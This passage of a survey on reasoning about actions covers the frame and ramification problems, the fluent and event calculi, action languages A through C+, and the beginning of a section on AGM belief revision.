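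Some questions remain hard despite the theorem. If the facts about S0 are incomplete and involve unlimited numbers of objects, there may be no program that is guaranteed to answer even the regressed question. Regression can also lengthen the formula. If each axiom has two fluents on its right side, a question about ten actions may expand to 1,024 fluents before simplification. And the theorem covers only questions that name their actions, so a planner has to propose a sequence before it can use regression to check it. A robot with thousands of past actions would do better to update its description of the world once and discard the old one, but this approach, called progression, is difficult too for first-order theories.

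### Why "sometimes"

Reiter's title describes *a simple solution (sometimes)*. Soutchanski explains that "sometimes" limits the solution to simple deterministic actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have no effects through constraints between fluents.

An action with an unpredictable result does not fit the form. After a coin toss, the coin shows heads or tails, but no condition on the prior situation determines which, so there is no correct γ+ for "heads". The same is true of picking up a block when nothing determines which one.

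Indirect effects pose a different difficulty because the derivation uses only the effect axioms. If Fred is walking when the shot kills him, he also stops walking, so someone has to add the shot to the ways "walking" becomes false, and do the same for every other consequence of dying. McIlraith showed how a program can do this when the dependencies between fluents contain no cycles.

Brachman and Levesque (2005) list other limits, including that the theory allows no hidden events. The stolen car scenario therefore leads to a contradiction, as it does in PMON.

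Schubert accepted that Reiter's extension of his method was elegant but thought that its main assumption, completeness, often fails. He gave the example of a robot that goes to an object x and is then next to x, but may also be next to other things near x, depending on its exact path. So it is false that the robot is next to something if and only if it went there. We can still say that the robot comes to be next to x only if it went to x or to something near x, and this is enough to conclude that it is not next to an object on the far side of the room. Schubert therefore kept effect axioms and closure axioms separate, so that one could state sufficient conditions for a change and necessary conditions for it without claiming that they coincide.

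His version can describe more cases, and it leaves a question open where the modeller doesn't know the answer. But without the double arrow there is nothing to substitute, so regression as Reiter defined it is not available. Later researchers mostly accepted the stronger assumption to keep regression, then tried to loosen the other restrictions. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) still builds on Reiter's calculus.

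### Carrying facts forward

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, the effort of writing down what actions leave unchanged, from the *inferential* frame problem, the effort of working it out. He regarded successor state axioms as an excellent solution to the representational problem. But a proof that needs a fact in a later situation still has to carry it past every action in between, using an axiom each time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards State Update Axioms* (1998), Thielscher wrote that, for the inferential problem, "nothing seems gained" by replacing frame axioms with successor state axioms.

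The objection also applies to regression, which moves each fluent back through the actions one at a time. Schubert gave a partial answer in 1990, showing that the sleeping dog strategy of STRIPS, in which a program leaves a fact alone until something alters it, is logically sound when it is based on explanation closure. A program can then skip many of the steps in a full proof.

Thielscher wanted the proof itself to be short. One way is to write an axiom for each action instead of each fluent. Each axiom takes a complete list of the facts that hold in one situation and gives the complete list for the next, so one step carries all the facts forward. But this works only if the list is complete, and in most interesting problems the reasoner doesn't know everything about S0.

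His remedy was the fluent calculus, which Steffen Hölldobler and Josef Schneeberger had introduced in 1990. He rebuilt it on the situation calculus. It represents a whole state as a single term, in which the symbol ◦ joins facts in any order and a variable can stand for the facts we don't know.

His example is a small murder mystery of its own. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it and dies of poisoning, and a witness is sure that the tea was not poisoned beforehand. The initial state is

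State(S0) = alive(nephew) ◦ alive(aunt) ◦ z,

where z is everything else that is true, and we know only that poisoned(tea) is not in it. The axioms that describe the actions, called state update axioms, add or remove facts:

```
if x is poisoned in s and y is not:
    State(do(mix(p, x, y), s)) = State(s) ◦ poisoned(y)
if p is alive in s and x is poisoned:
    State(do(drink(p, x), s)) ◦ alive(p) = State(s)
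otherwise the state stays the same.
```

The equation for drinking expresses the loss of alive(p) by setting the new state plus alive(p) equal to the old state. This works only if a state never contains the same fact twice, which a separate axiom ensures.

If the milk was poisoned, the state is alive(nephew) ◦ alive(aunt) ◦ z ◦ poisoned(tea) after the mixing and alive(nephew) ◦ z ◦ poisoned(tea) after the drink. If it was not, neither action changes anything and the aunt is still alive at the end. Since she is dead, the milk was poisoned. The fact that the nephew is alive carried over through both actions without any inference about it, as did everything in z, including facts that nobody has identified.

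In general, a state update axiom has the form

State(do(a, s)) ◦ (facts removed) = State(s) ◦ (facts added).

This is close to the add and delete lists of STRIPS, but it is an ordinary logical formula and works with incomplete knowledge. An axiom can also allow either of two updates, which is how Thielscher represents the coin toss. He showed how to derive the update axioms mechanically from the same effect axioms that Reiter starts from, and proved that the same fluents hold after an action in both theories.

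The procedure needs an axiom for each combination of conditions under which an action has its effects. For a shot that can kill and also unloads the gun, there are four combinations, but one is contradictory, so three axioms are needed. An action with n conditional effects can require up to 2ⁿ axioms. Thielscher thought this acceptable because most actions have very few effects.

An exploding bomb that destroys everything nearby is harder to handle, because the description of the action does not determine how many things it destroys. The update axiom can then only define the set of added facts without listing them, and the inferential advantage is lost at that step. Not every problem benefits, either. If each fact is needed only in the situation where it first arises, no facts need to be carried forward, and the reasoner has the extra work of comparing states whose facts may be in any order.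 Thielscher left the question of which problems the fluent calculus actually solves faster to future research.

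## Events and action languages, 1986 to 1998

Kowalski and Sergot (1986) made Thielscher's complaint about carrying each fact past every action before Reiter's axioms appeared. In *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, they called this step "so computationally inefficient as to be intolerable" and blamed it on the situation calculus's use of global situations. Instead of global situations, their event calculus uses events on a time line, and each event starts some fluents and ends others.

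They had databases and the understanding of stories in mind. Their main example is a staff database that receives four reports in this order:

1. The university hired Mary as a lecturer on 10 May 1970.
2. John left as a lecturer on 1 June 1975.
3. Mary left as a professor on 1 October 1980.
4. The university promoted Mary from lecturer to professor on 1 June 1975.

After three reports, the database knows when Mary's lectureship began and when her professorship ended. The fourth report, of her promotion, supplies the date when the lectureship ended and the professorship began. An ordinary database would have to receive the reports in the order of the events, and would replace "lecturer" with "professor" when it received the report of the promotion. The event calculus never deletes anything. It records that the promotion ended Mary's lectureship, so the database can still answer questions about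 her position in 1971.

### The main rule

Kowalski and Sergot reasoned about periods of time. Kowalski later simplified the calculus, and most authors now use a version with time points, such as the one given by Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*:

```
HoldsAt(f, t2)  if  Happens(a, t1) and Initiates(a, f, t1)
                    and t1 < t2 and not Clipped(t1, f, t2)

Clipped(t1, f, t2)  if  Happens(a, t) and Terminates(a, f, t)
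                        and t1 < t < t2
```

A fluent holds at a time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it. Suppose we ask whether Mary was a professor on 16 February 1978. Her promotion in 1975 started the professorship. The program then searches for a proof that something ended it before February 1978. The only event that ends it is her departure in 1980, so the search fails and the program derives that she was a professor.

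Under this treatment of "not", called negation as failure, "not p" counts as true if every attempt to prove p fails. It implements the law of inertia. Nobody has to write an axiom saying that John's departure does not change Mary's rank, because the program only looks for events that end her professorship. The reasoning is also non-monotonic. If someone reports that Mary left in January 1978 and that the university rehired her in October 1979, the program can prove "Clipped" and withdraws its conclusion about February.

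Negation as failure can give wrong answers when the records are incomplete. Kowalski and Sergot imagine that the university hires Jack as a professor twice, with no report that he left in between. Some unreported event must have ended his first professorship, but a program that considers only reported events will not find it. They therefore added rules that infer an end somewhere between the two hirings. If a later report gives the actual date, the program drops the inferred end.

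The simplified rule also works only forwards in time. No report mentions John's hiring, so the rule cannot show that he was a lecturer on 30 May 1975, two days before he left. The 1986 version allowed this inference backwards from his departure, although Kowalski and Sergot thought it debatable whether the program should make it.

Shanahan applied the event calculus to the Yale shooting story, with a sneeze in place of the wait. Loading initiates "loaded", a shot terminates "alive" if the gun is loaded, and the sneeze has no listed effects. He used circumscription instead of negation as failure, and circumscribed the list of effects and the list of events separately before combining them with the main rule. This removes the trade-off that Hanks and McDermott found, for the same reason that Lifschitz's list of causes did. For theories like this one, the circumscription amounts to replacing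 each "if" with "exactly when". Shanahan compared the result to Reiter's solution.

He also let an action suspend inertia for a fluent, much as Sandewall's occlusion does. In a variant of the story, someone spins the gun's cylinder before firing, and the formalism correctly leaves open whether Fred survives. Shanahan pointed out a flaw in this simple treatment. The suspended fluent can change freely, so in some models the gun switches between loaded and unloaded many times before the shot.

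### What happened and what could happen

The event calculus describes the single course of events that took place. In the situation calculus, do(shoot, s) and do(wait, s) both exist whichever action anyone performs, so a theory can compare the two situations directly.

A narrative may contain simultaneous events, such as John's departure and Mary's promotion, which have the same date. It may also leave the order of some events open. Kowalski and Sergot's example "John went to the theatre after he came home from work" gives an order but no times. Simultaneous and unordered events are harder to represent in a history in Reiter's sense, which is a strict sequence of single actions.

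Planning is more direct in the situation calculus than in the event calculus. As Reiter stressed in the *NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change*, a plan in the situation calculus is a situation, and a planner can find it by deduction, as Green's program did. Planning in the event calculus requires abduction, the search for extra premises that would explain a given conclusion. The planner looks for events that would bring about the goal if they happened.

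Abduction also suits the stolen car problem. If the theory includes theft as a possible event, the owner can explain the missing car by assuming a theft at some time t during the day. The rules do not favour any value of t, so the theory does not imply that the theft happened at the last minute, the conclusion that follows from chronological minimisation.

### A small language as a standard

By the early 1990s the field had circumscription in several forms, successor state axioms and the event calculus, and it had no common way to say that one of them was right. Sandewall defined correctness through a general model of the world. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz chose something smaller. In 1993 they defined a language called A, with only three kinds of statement:

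```
a causes f if P
initially f
f after a1, ..., an
```

Here f is a fluent or its negation, and P is a possibly empty list of conditions. A has its own definition of which conclusions follow from a set of such statements, independent of circumscription, logic programs or any other formalism. One can therefore translate a description from A into another logic and check whether that logic yields the same conclusions.

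The definition rests on a rule for the next state. We can write a state s as a set that contains, for each fluent, either the fluent or its negation. Let E(a, s) be the set of direct effects of a in s, that is, every f for which there is a statement "a causes f if P" whose conditions hold in s. The next state s′ must satisfy

E(a, s) ⊆ s′ ⊆ E(a, s) ∪ s,

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∪ joins two sets. On the left, every direct effect must hold in the new state. On the right, anything else in the new state must come from the old one. So we apply the direct effects and keep everything else, which is what STRIPS does with its add and delete lists, except that the effects here can depend on the state. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe A as essentially the propositional part of the planning language that Pednault had designed.

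If an action has contradictory effects in some state, no s′ can satisfy the rule. In the 1998 version of the language, the action is then not executable in that state. In the 1993 version, a pair of statements giving contradictory effects made the whole description inconsistent. The later convention can express preconditions, since one can forbid an action wherever a condition fails by giving it two contradictory effects in those states. Gelfond and Lifschitz translated STRIPS operators into A in this way.

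### Three statements worked out

The shooting story needs three statements if the shot also empties the gun:

```
load causes loaded
shoot causes ¬alive if loaded
shoot causes ¬loaded
```

Take the state {alive, loaded} and the action shoot. The conditions of both statements about shooting hold, so E is {¬alive, ¬loaded}, and this is also the next state. In {alive, ¬loaded}, E is only {¬loaded}. The new state must settle whether Fred is alive, and it can take this only from the old state, so he remains alive. Doing the same for every state and action gives the whole transition system:

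| State | after load | after shoot | after wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, unloaded | alive, loaded |
| alive, unloaded | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded |
| dead, loaded | dead, loaded | dead, unloaded | dead, loaded |
| dead, unloaded | dead, loaded | dead, unloaded | dead, unloaded |

No statement mentions waiting, so E is empty and the state stays the same.

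The other two kinds of statement narrow down the starting state. Adding "initially alive" leaves only the first two rows. Adding "¬alive after shoot, wait" rules out the second row, because Fred would still be alive after both actions from that state. The starting state must therefore be the first row, so "initially loaded" follows, which solves the murder mystery.

We can also write the transition system as ordinary propositional formulas by giving each fluent and action a time stamp. Let loaded_t mean that the gun is loaded at step t, and shoot_t that someone shoots between steps t and t+1:

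```
loaded_(t+1)  ↔  load_t ∨ (loaded_t ∧ ¬shoot_t)
alive_(t+1)   ↔  alive_t ∧ ¬(shoot_t ∧ loaded_t)
```

A further formula requires exactly one action at each step. The formulas for fluents such as "loaded" are Reiter's successor state axioms with numbered steps in place of histories. In the formula for "loaded", load_t is the condition γ+ for becoming true and shoot_t is the condition γ− for becoming false. Because the steps are numbered, a story of fixed length needs only finitely many formulas, all without variables. Three steps of this story take six formulas, besides the ones that require a single action at each step.

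A program that searches for truth values satisfying a set of formulas can now find plans. Suppose Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded at step 0, and the goal is for Fred to be dead at step 2. According to the formula for "alive", Fred dies only if someone shoots a loaded gun, so the plan must be to load at step 0 and shoot at step 1. The values that satisfy the formulas give this plan. This method, called satisfiability planning, is safe only if the formulas fix the starting state. If they leave out whether the gun is loaded, the program may set "loaded" to true at step 0 and return "shoot, wait", a plan that fails if the gun is actually unloaded.

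### What the proofs established

A translation from A into another logic is sound if everything the logic proves also follows in A, and complete if the logic proves everything that follows in A. According to Baral and Gelfond's *Representing Concurrent Actions in Extended Logic Programming* (1993), Gelfond and Lifschitz translated their language A into extended logic programs. These programs have two negations, where "not p" means that the program fails to prove p and "¬p" means that it proves p false. With only the first, a program would treat a gun whose condition is unknown as unloaded.

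Gelfond and Lifschitz proved their translation sound, under a restriction on which statements may occur together, but it is not complete. For example, given only the statement "fill causes full if ¬full", the tank is full after filling whether or not it was full before, so "full after fill" follows in A. The program cannot derive this, because it does not consider the two cases separately and can derive neither "full" nor "¬full" for the initial state, so neither the effect rule nor the inertia rule applies. In 1997 a contributor to the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change reported several logic-programming versions of the situation calculus that were both sound and complete for action languages, but acknowledged that the mathematics of classical logic was still better developed.

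In *Soundness and Completeness Theorems for Three Formalizations of Action*, Kartha (1993) translated A into three earlier formalizations, by Pednault, Reiter and Baker, and proved each translation sound and complete. The three methods therefore agree on every story that A can express, even though Baker's uses circumscription and Reiter's uses classical axioms. Earlier comparisons had relied on a few examples.

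The agreement holds only for what A can express. Every action in A has at most one result, so A cannot describe a coin toss, for which Baker's method gives the wrong answer. The theorems also do not show that A itself is right, since inertia is part of its definition. The argument for A is that its definition is two lines long and easier to check against intuition than a circumscription axiom.

Gelfond and Lifschitz later wrote that in 1993 they had "regrettably, glossed over" an ambiguity in their language's expression "f after a". It can mean that someone did a and f was then true, or that f would be true if someone did a. The hypothetical reading becomes obscure with nondeterministic actions, because it is unclear what it means to assume that a coin would come up heads if Jack tossed it. In 1998 they separated the language that describes actions from the languages for asking questions.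 One of these, called Q, is about what has happened, as in the event calculus. Another, R, adds hypothetical questions at any point in the sequence of events. In R one can state that someone loaded the gun and then waited, and ask whether Fred would have died if they had shot instead.

Baral and Gelfond extended A with simultaneous actions, which cannot always be treated as a sequence. In their survey, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a table with a glass of water on it, where lifting both ends at once has a different result from lifting one and then the other. Languages B, C and C+ added static laws, and other descendants of A describe an agent's beliefs.

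### Running the descriptions

Logic programs of this kind became practical through answer set programming. The programmer writes rules, and a solver finds the answer sets, which are the sets of facts that the rules fully justify. The inertia rule for the gun is

loaded(t+1) ← loaded(t), not ¬loaded(t+1),

where ← means "if". The gun stays loaded unless there is proof that it is unloaded.

The test for a candidate set of facts deletes every rule that contains "not p" for some p in the set, then drops the remaining "not" conditions. The candidate is an answer set if the remaining rules yield exactly its members. Suppose the gun is loaded at step 1 and someone waits. A candidate with loaded(2) passes, because the inertia rule remains and yields loaded(2). A candidate with ¬loaded(2) fails, because no rule yields ¬loaded(2). The rule for shooting derives Fred's death from a loaded gun, and a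 logic program cannot use it in reverse to infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded. The unwanted Yale model arose from that reverse inference.

For planning, one adds rules that let the solver choose any action at each step, and a constraint that rejects every answer set in which the goal fails. Each remaining answer set contains a plan. Lifschitz (2002), in *Answer set programming and plan generation*, credits the idea to Subrahmanian and Zaniolo, and argues that actions are easier to describe this way than in satisfiability planning, because negation as failure expresses inertia directly. The solver writes out the rules for every object and time step, then searches with techniques also used to solve propositional formulas. Lifschitz and Turner, in *Representing Transition Systems by Logic Programs*, gave translations from the action language C, so that a user can write causal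 laws and have the program generated automatically.

In 2014, members of the Texas Action Group, Lifschitz's research group in Austin, used such a description to plan the tasks of real mobile robots. They wrote it in BC, a later language that combines features of B and C+. The robots learned the costs of their actions from experience, and the planner used these estimates to choose among the plans that reached the goal.

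## Indirect effects and causal laws, 1987 to 2004

A description in language A lists every effect of every action. That is practical for a simple example such as shooting someone with a gun, but most actions have further effects that depend on the circumstances. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a switch that turns on a bulb. The bulb lights the room, which lets someone read there, but nobody would mention reading when describing the switch. Accounting for such indirect effects without listing them is the ramification problem, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues credit to Finger (1987). In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) writes that people often misdescribe Finger's thesis, the source of the name, and that it used the logical consequences of a goal to narrow a planner's search.

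Thielscher also counted the laws needed to list the effects explicitly. Suppose a main switch feeds n circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. The effects of the main switch depend on the positions of all the others, so describing them fully takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. It takes only n formulas to state, for each circuit, that its bulb is on exactly when its own switch and the main switch are both closed. A formula like this, which is true in every possible state, is called a state constraint, and the hard part is deriving the right effects from it.

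### The suitcase

In *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, Lin (1995) uses the example of a suitcase that springs open if both its latches are up. The constraint is up1 ∧ up2 → open. Initially, latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the case is closed. Someone then lifts latch 1.

The constraint excludes the state in which both latches are up and the case is closed, so something besides latch 1 has to change. If we look for the states that satisfy the constraint and differ as little as possible from the old one, we find two:

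| | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Case | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | down | up | closed | |
| Case opens | up | up | open | latch 1, case |
| Latch 2 drops | up | down | closed | latch 1, latch 2 |

Neither set of changes contains the other, so the two tie, as in the Yale shooting problem. By minimising change, we can conclude only that either the case opens or latch 2 drops.

However, the constraint is logically equivalent to up1 ∧ ¬open → ¬up2. Someone who sees that latch 1 is up and the case is closed can use this version to infer that latch 2 is down. Thielscher calls this evidential information. It doesn't imply that lifting latch 1 can push latch 2 down.

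McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, makes the same point about a switch and a light. Suppose the light is on in every state in which the switch is closed. This would be true if closing the switch turned on the light, but also if the light going off opened the switch, or if something else controlled both. We can turn on the light by closing the switch only in the first case. McCain compares the mistake of ignoring this difference to one in older versions of decision theory. If a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, smoking is evidence of cancer, but giving up smoking will not prevent cancer.

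### Constraints that forbid

Some constraints should produce no indirect effects. Lin and Reiter (1994), in *State Constraints Revisited*, distinguished ramification constraints, which produce indirect effects, from qualification constraints, which make actions impossible. Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith had drawn the same distinction in 1988. In a simplified version of Lin and Reiter's example, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. Block 2 is yellow, and someone wants to paint block 1 yellow. If we treat the decree as a ramification constraint, painting block 1 yellow changes the colour of block 2. The decree should instead make it impossible to paint block 1 yellow while block 2 is yellow.

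A constraint's logical content does not determine whether it is a ramification or a qualification constraint. McIlraith's *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* (1997), which describes machines so that a program can find their faults, offers two rules of thumb. An "if … then" formula is usually a ramification constraint, and a formula that forbids a combination, such as running the pump while filling the tank by hand, is usually a qualification constraint. She had no provably correct method for telling them apart. No method that looks only at logical content can be correct, because "if both latches are up, the case is open" is equivalent to "the latches are never both up with the case closed".

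The same constraint can also produce an indirect effect in one case and make an action impossible in another. One example is the constraint that Fred is alive if he is walking. When a shot kills him while he is walking, he should also stop walking. When he is dead and someone tries to entice him to walk, the constraint should make the action impossible, but minimising change brings him back to life.

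### Sorting the fluents

One remedy is to rank the fluents. In 1990 Lifschitz applied the law of inertia only to some fluents, which he called "in the frame". In the suitcase example, the latches would be in the frame and the case would not. A change to the case then counts for less than a change to a latch, so the case opens.

Thielscher objected with an example of a circuit in which one switch belongs in both groups. The lamp is on when switch 1 is up and switch 2 is closed. A relay is active when switch 1 is down and switch 3 is closed, and an active relay pulls switch 2 open. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed and switch 3 is open. If someone closes switch 3, the relay should become active and open switch 2. But if all three switches are in the frame, another outcome changes equally few of them: switch 1 flips up by itself, the relay stays inactive and the lamp comes on.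 The difficulty is that switch 2 affects the lamp but is itself affected by the relay. One could add a third group between the two, but this would put switches of the same kind in different groups, and larger circuits might need still more groups.

### Laws with a direction

Lin's solution was to add causation to the situation calculus. His formula Caused(p, v, s) means that something, which he leaves unspecified, causes fluent p to have value v in situation s. Actions can trigger it, and so can other fluents:

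```
Caused(up1, true, do(lift1, s))
up1(s) ∧ up2(s)  →  Caused(open, true, s)
```

A fluent has whatever value something causes it to have, and a fluent with no cause keeps its old value. Circumscription limits Caused to what the axioms require. When someone lifts latch 1, no axiom gives a cause for latch 2 to drop, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the case to be open.

In the same year, McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, reached a similar result with a single equation. They wrote static laws as rules of the form φ ⇒ ψ, meaning roughly that φ's being true makes ψ true. Let S be the old state, E the direct effects of the action and T a candidate for the next state, with each state written as the set of facts true in it. T is a possible next state if

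T = the set of all facts that follow from (S ∩ T) ∪ E by logic and the static laws.

S ∩ T contains the facts that stay the same, which need no cause. Every fact that is new in T has to follow from the direct effects and the unchanged facts. T appears on both sides, so we have to guess a candidate and then check it. For the suitcase, S is {¬up1, up2, ¬open}, E is {up1}, and the only law is up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open:

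| Candidate T | Unchanged facts, S ∩ T | What follows with up1 | Equal to T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| up1, up2, open | up2 | up1, up2, open | yes |
| up1, ¬up2, ¬open | ¬open | up1, ¬open | no, ¬up2 is missing |
| up1, up2, ¬open | up2, ¬open | a contradiction | no |

The case opens, and latch 2 stays up. In the middle row, a classical formula would let us infer ¬up2 from up1 and ¬open, but the rule allows inference only from left to right. McCain and Turner proved that writing the constraints in the equation as ordinary formulas instead of rules gives a form of minimal change that Marianne Winslett defined in 1988 and that researchers also use for belief update.

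Their notation also distinguishes the two kinds of constraint. A ramification constraint φ becomes True ⇒ φ, so φ has a cause in every state. A qualification constraint becomes ¬φ ⇒ False, which can exclude a candidate but can't add a new fact. If we write the emperor's decree as yellow1 ∧ yellow2 ⇒ False, the equation has no solution when someone tries to paint block 1 yellow, so the action is impossible.

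The choice of law matters even when the laws exclude the same states. McCain lists four ways to write the constraint that Fred walks only if he is alive. Each gives a different combination of answers about shooting him while he walks and enticing him when he is dead:

| Static law | Shoot Fred while he is walking | Entice dead Fred to walk |
|---|---|---|
| True ⇒ (walking → alive) | he dies and stops walking | he comes back to life |
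| ¬(walking → alive) ⇒ False | impossible | impossible |
| walking ⇒ alive | impossible | he comes back to life |
| ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking | he dies and stops walking | impossible |

Only the last law is right in both columns. It expresses that death stops people walking but walking doesn't keep them alive. The modeller has to know this direction of causation, because the formula "walking → alive" does not contain it.

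McIlraith took the direction from the arrow that the modeller had already written. In her example from a power plant, water enters a tank if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on. When someone turns on the pump, minimising change gives three outcomes: water enters the tank, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks. She assumed that a constraint can change only the fluent on the right of its arrow, which leaves the first outcome. Her program then compiles the constraints into successor state axioms, so regression still works. For the suitcase, if nothing closes the case, the axiom is

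open(do(a, s)) ↔ open(s) ∨ (up1(do(a, s)) ∧ up2(do(a, s))),

and the axioms for the latches replace the two fluents on the right with conditions on s. Her program cannot handle cycles of dependency between fluents, but Lin and Soutchanski (2011), in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited*, showed that such a compilation is sometimes possible even with them.

### One effect at a time

Thielscher computes the indirect effects one after another. After applying the direct effects he has a provisional state, which may violate the constraints. He then repairs it with causal relationships such as

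up1 causes open if up2.

This relationship applies if up1 is among the effects so far, up2 is true and the case is still closed. Applying it to the provisional state {up1, up2, ¬open} opens the case and adds "open" to the list of effects. The resulting state {up1, up2, open} satisfies the constraint, so it is a next state.

The method needs the list of effects as well as the provisional state. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they cannot both be closed. Closing either one while the other is closed leads to the same provisional state, with both closed. The switch just closed should stay closed and the other should jump open, but only the list of effects records which switch was just closed.

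A program can generate the relationships once the modeller states which fluents can directly influence which others, for instance that each latch can influence the case but not the other latch. The program goes through the ways in which an effect could violate a constraint and produces a relationship for each repair that the influences allow. For the main switch with ten circuits, it produces 40 relationships, compared with 2,048 laws.

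Thielscher proved that, for static laws with no "or" on the right, the steps find every next state that McCain and Turner's equation allows. They can also find more. In another of his circuits, closing switch 1 turns on both a lamp and a relay, and the relay then pulls switch 2 open, which turns the lamp off again. A detector beside the lamp switches on at any flash and stays on. At the end the lamp is certainly off, but we don't know whether it flashed before the relay acted. The steps give both answers:

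- If the relay acts before the lamp lights, switch 2 opens and the detector stays off.
- If the lamp lights first, it sets off the detector, and then the relay opens switch 2 and the lamp goes off.

The equation gives only the first. In a candidate state with the detector on, the lamp is off, so nothing in that state explains why the detector is on. The equation therefore implies that the detector certainly stays off, which Thielscher rightly thought too optimistic. A defender of the equation could treat the flash as a separate state, with the relay acting one step later. But Thielscher informally advised that one step should cover everything that happens until someone could intervene, and nobody could intervene during the flash.

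Another of Thielscher's arguments against static laws is weaker. A turkey standing on a trapdoor dies if someone opens it, but no turkey will walk onto an open trapdoor, so enticing it there should be impossible. The law "on the trapdoor and trapdoor open ⇒ not alive" does not specify which condition came last, and he concluded that static laws cannot distinguish the two cases. However, his own description of enticing lists "alive" among its effects. With that description, the equation correctly has no solution when the trapdoor is open. The turkey dies in the equation's solution only if the description lists just the turkey's new position.

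### The languages B, C and C+

Gelfond and Lifschitz's language B extends A with static laws and uses McCain and Turner's 1995 equation to define the next state. The suitcase takes three lines:

```
lift1 causes up1
lift2 causes up2
open if up1, up2
```

In B every fluent obeys the law of inertia, as in A. The language C, which Enrico Giunchiglia and Lifschitz introduced in 1998, makes inertia optional. It is based on causal theories, in which every fact about the world must have a cause. Its laws have two forms:

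```
caused F if G
caused F if G after H
```

Here F and G are about the new state, and H is about the old state and the actions performed in it. To test a transition, we collect F from every law whose G is true in the new state and whose H is true of the old state and the actions. The transition is possible if the new state is the only one that satisfies all the collected formulas.

Inertia for latch 2 is then a pair of ordinary laws:

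```
caused up2 if up2 after up2
caused ¬up2 if ¬up2 after ¬up2
```

If latch 2 was up and is still up, that is enough to cause it to be up. Suppose the other fluents have similar laws and someone lifts latch 1. For the state in which the case opens, we collect up1, up2 and open, and only that state satisfies all three. For the state in which latch 2 drops, we collect up1 and ¬open. Neither concerns latch 2, so this state is not the only one that fits, and C excludes it.

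McCain and Turner (1997), in *Causal Theories of Action and Change*, point out that causal theories can also describe nondeterminism, concurrent actions and things that change by themselves. C has simple laws for each of these. A coin toss needs two:

```
caused heads if heads after toss
caused ¬heads if ¬heads after toss
```

Whichever side comes up has a cause, so both results are possible, including the coin turning over, which plain minimisation of change excluded. Several actions can happen at once because H can mention more than one. For the table with the glass of water, we can write that the water spills after someone lifts the left end and nobody lifts the right.

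For a fluent that changes by itself, we replace the inertia laws. For example, if a spring pulls latch 1 down unless someone is lifting it, we write "caused ¬up1 if ¬up1" instead. If someone lifts the latch and then waits, it is up after the first step and down after the second, though no action has lowered it.

Because C lets a fact explain itself, it can allow changes that nothing outside sets off. Take two meshed gears, each of which turns if the other does. In C the two laws are "caused turning1 if turning2" and "caused turning2 if turning1". If both gears are still and nobody touches them, C allows a next state in which both are turning, because each gear's turning explains the other's. In B, facts have to follow step by step from the direct effects and the unchanged facts, so the gears stay still.

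Like A, C has a translation into propositional formulas. McCain describes it for causal theories in which each law has a single fluent or its negation after "caused". Every such fact is true exactly when the conditions of one of its laws hold. For the suitcase, with no action that lowers a latch, two of the formulas are

```
open_(t+1)  ↔  (up1_(t+1) ∧ up2_(t+1)) ∨ (open_t ∧ open_(t+1))
¬up2_(t+1)  ↔  ¬up2_t ∧ ¬up2_(t+1)
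```

The second formula implies that latch 2 can be down only if it was down before. A satisfiability solver can use these formulas to make predictions and find plans. When actions are nondeterministic, the solver may find a plan that could succeed but is not certain to. For example, if the goal is heads, it can return "toss", since heads is one possible result. McCain's program therefore has a separate step that checks whether a plan is certain to work.

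*Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* traces this line of work from Lin's predicate through causal theories to C and the Causal Calculator, a program that plans and answers questions from descriptions in C. It also extends the approach to fluents with more than two values, an extension that became part of C+, which Giunchiglia, Lifschitz and colleagues published in 2004. In C+ an object's colour can be one fluent whose value is red, blue or green, so a red object painted blue stops being red without a separate law that nothing has two colours.

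None of these languages contains a relation of cause and effect between facts. McCain separates three statements, in increasing order of strength:

1. Whenever φ is true, ψ is true.
2. Whenever φ is true, something causes ψ.
3. φ causes ψ.

State constraints are of the weakest kind, and the laws of causal theories are of the middle kind. McCain argues that the middle kind is enough for prediction and planning, which depend only on which courses of events are causally possible, but not for explanation. Suppose one switch controls two lights, A and B. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, so the middle statement is true of A and B. If we used it to explain why B is on, we could answer "because A is on", but removing A's bulb would leave B on.

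## Belief update as distinct from belief revision, 1985 to now

Causal laws describe what each action does, but an agent often learns only a result, such as that the book is now on the floor, and has to work out what else to believe. Logicians treat this as an operation that takes a belief state b and a formula φ expressing the new information, and returns a new belief state. The first theory of such operations covered information that corrects or completes the agent's beliefs about an unchanging world. Within a few years, database researchers found that it gave wrong answers when the information was that something had changed.

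### Revision

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory of belief revision grew out of two separate interests. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had studied how legal codes change, and Peter Gärdenfors had studied conditional sentences. Their joint 1985 paper introduced what became the standard framework, known as AGM after their initials.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates the problem with someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. If compatriots are people born in the same country, she also believes that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then she learns that it is in Brazil. She has to give up at least one of her three original beliefs, and logic does not determine which.

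AGM does not determine it either, but it sets conditions that any reasonable way of choosing should meet. For a revision b * φ, the eight postulates are, in words:

1. The new beliefs include all their own logical consequences.
2. They include φ.
3. They include nothing that would not follow from simply adding φ to the old beliefs.
4. If φ does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them.
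5. The new beliefs are contradictory only if φ is a contradiction.
6. Logically equivalent pieces of news have the same result.
7. Revising by "φ and ψ" gives no belief that would not follow from revising by φ and then adding ψ.
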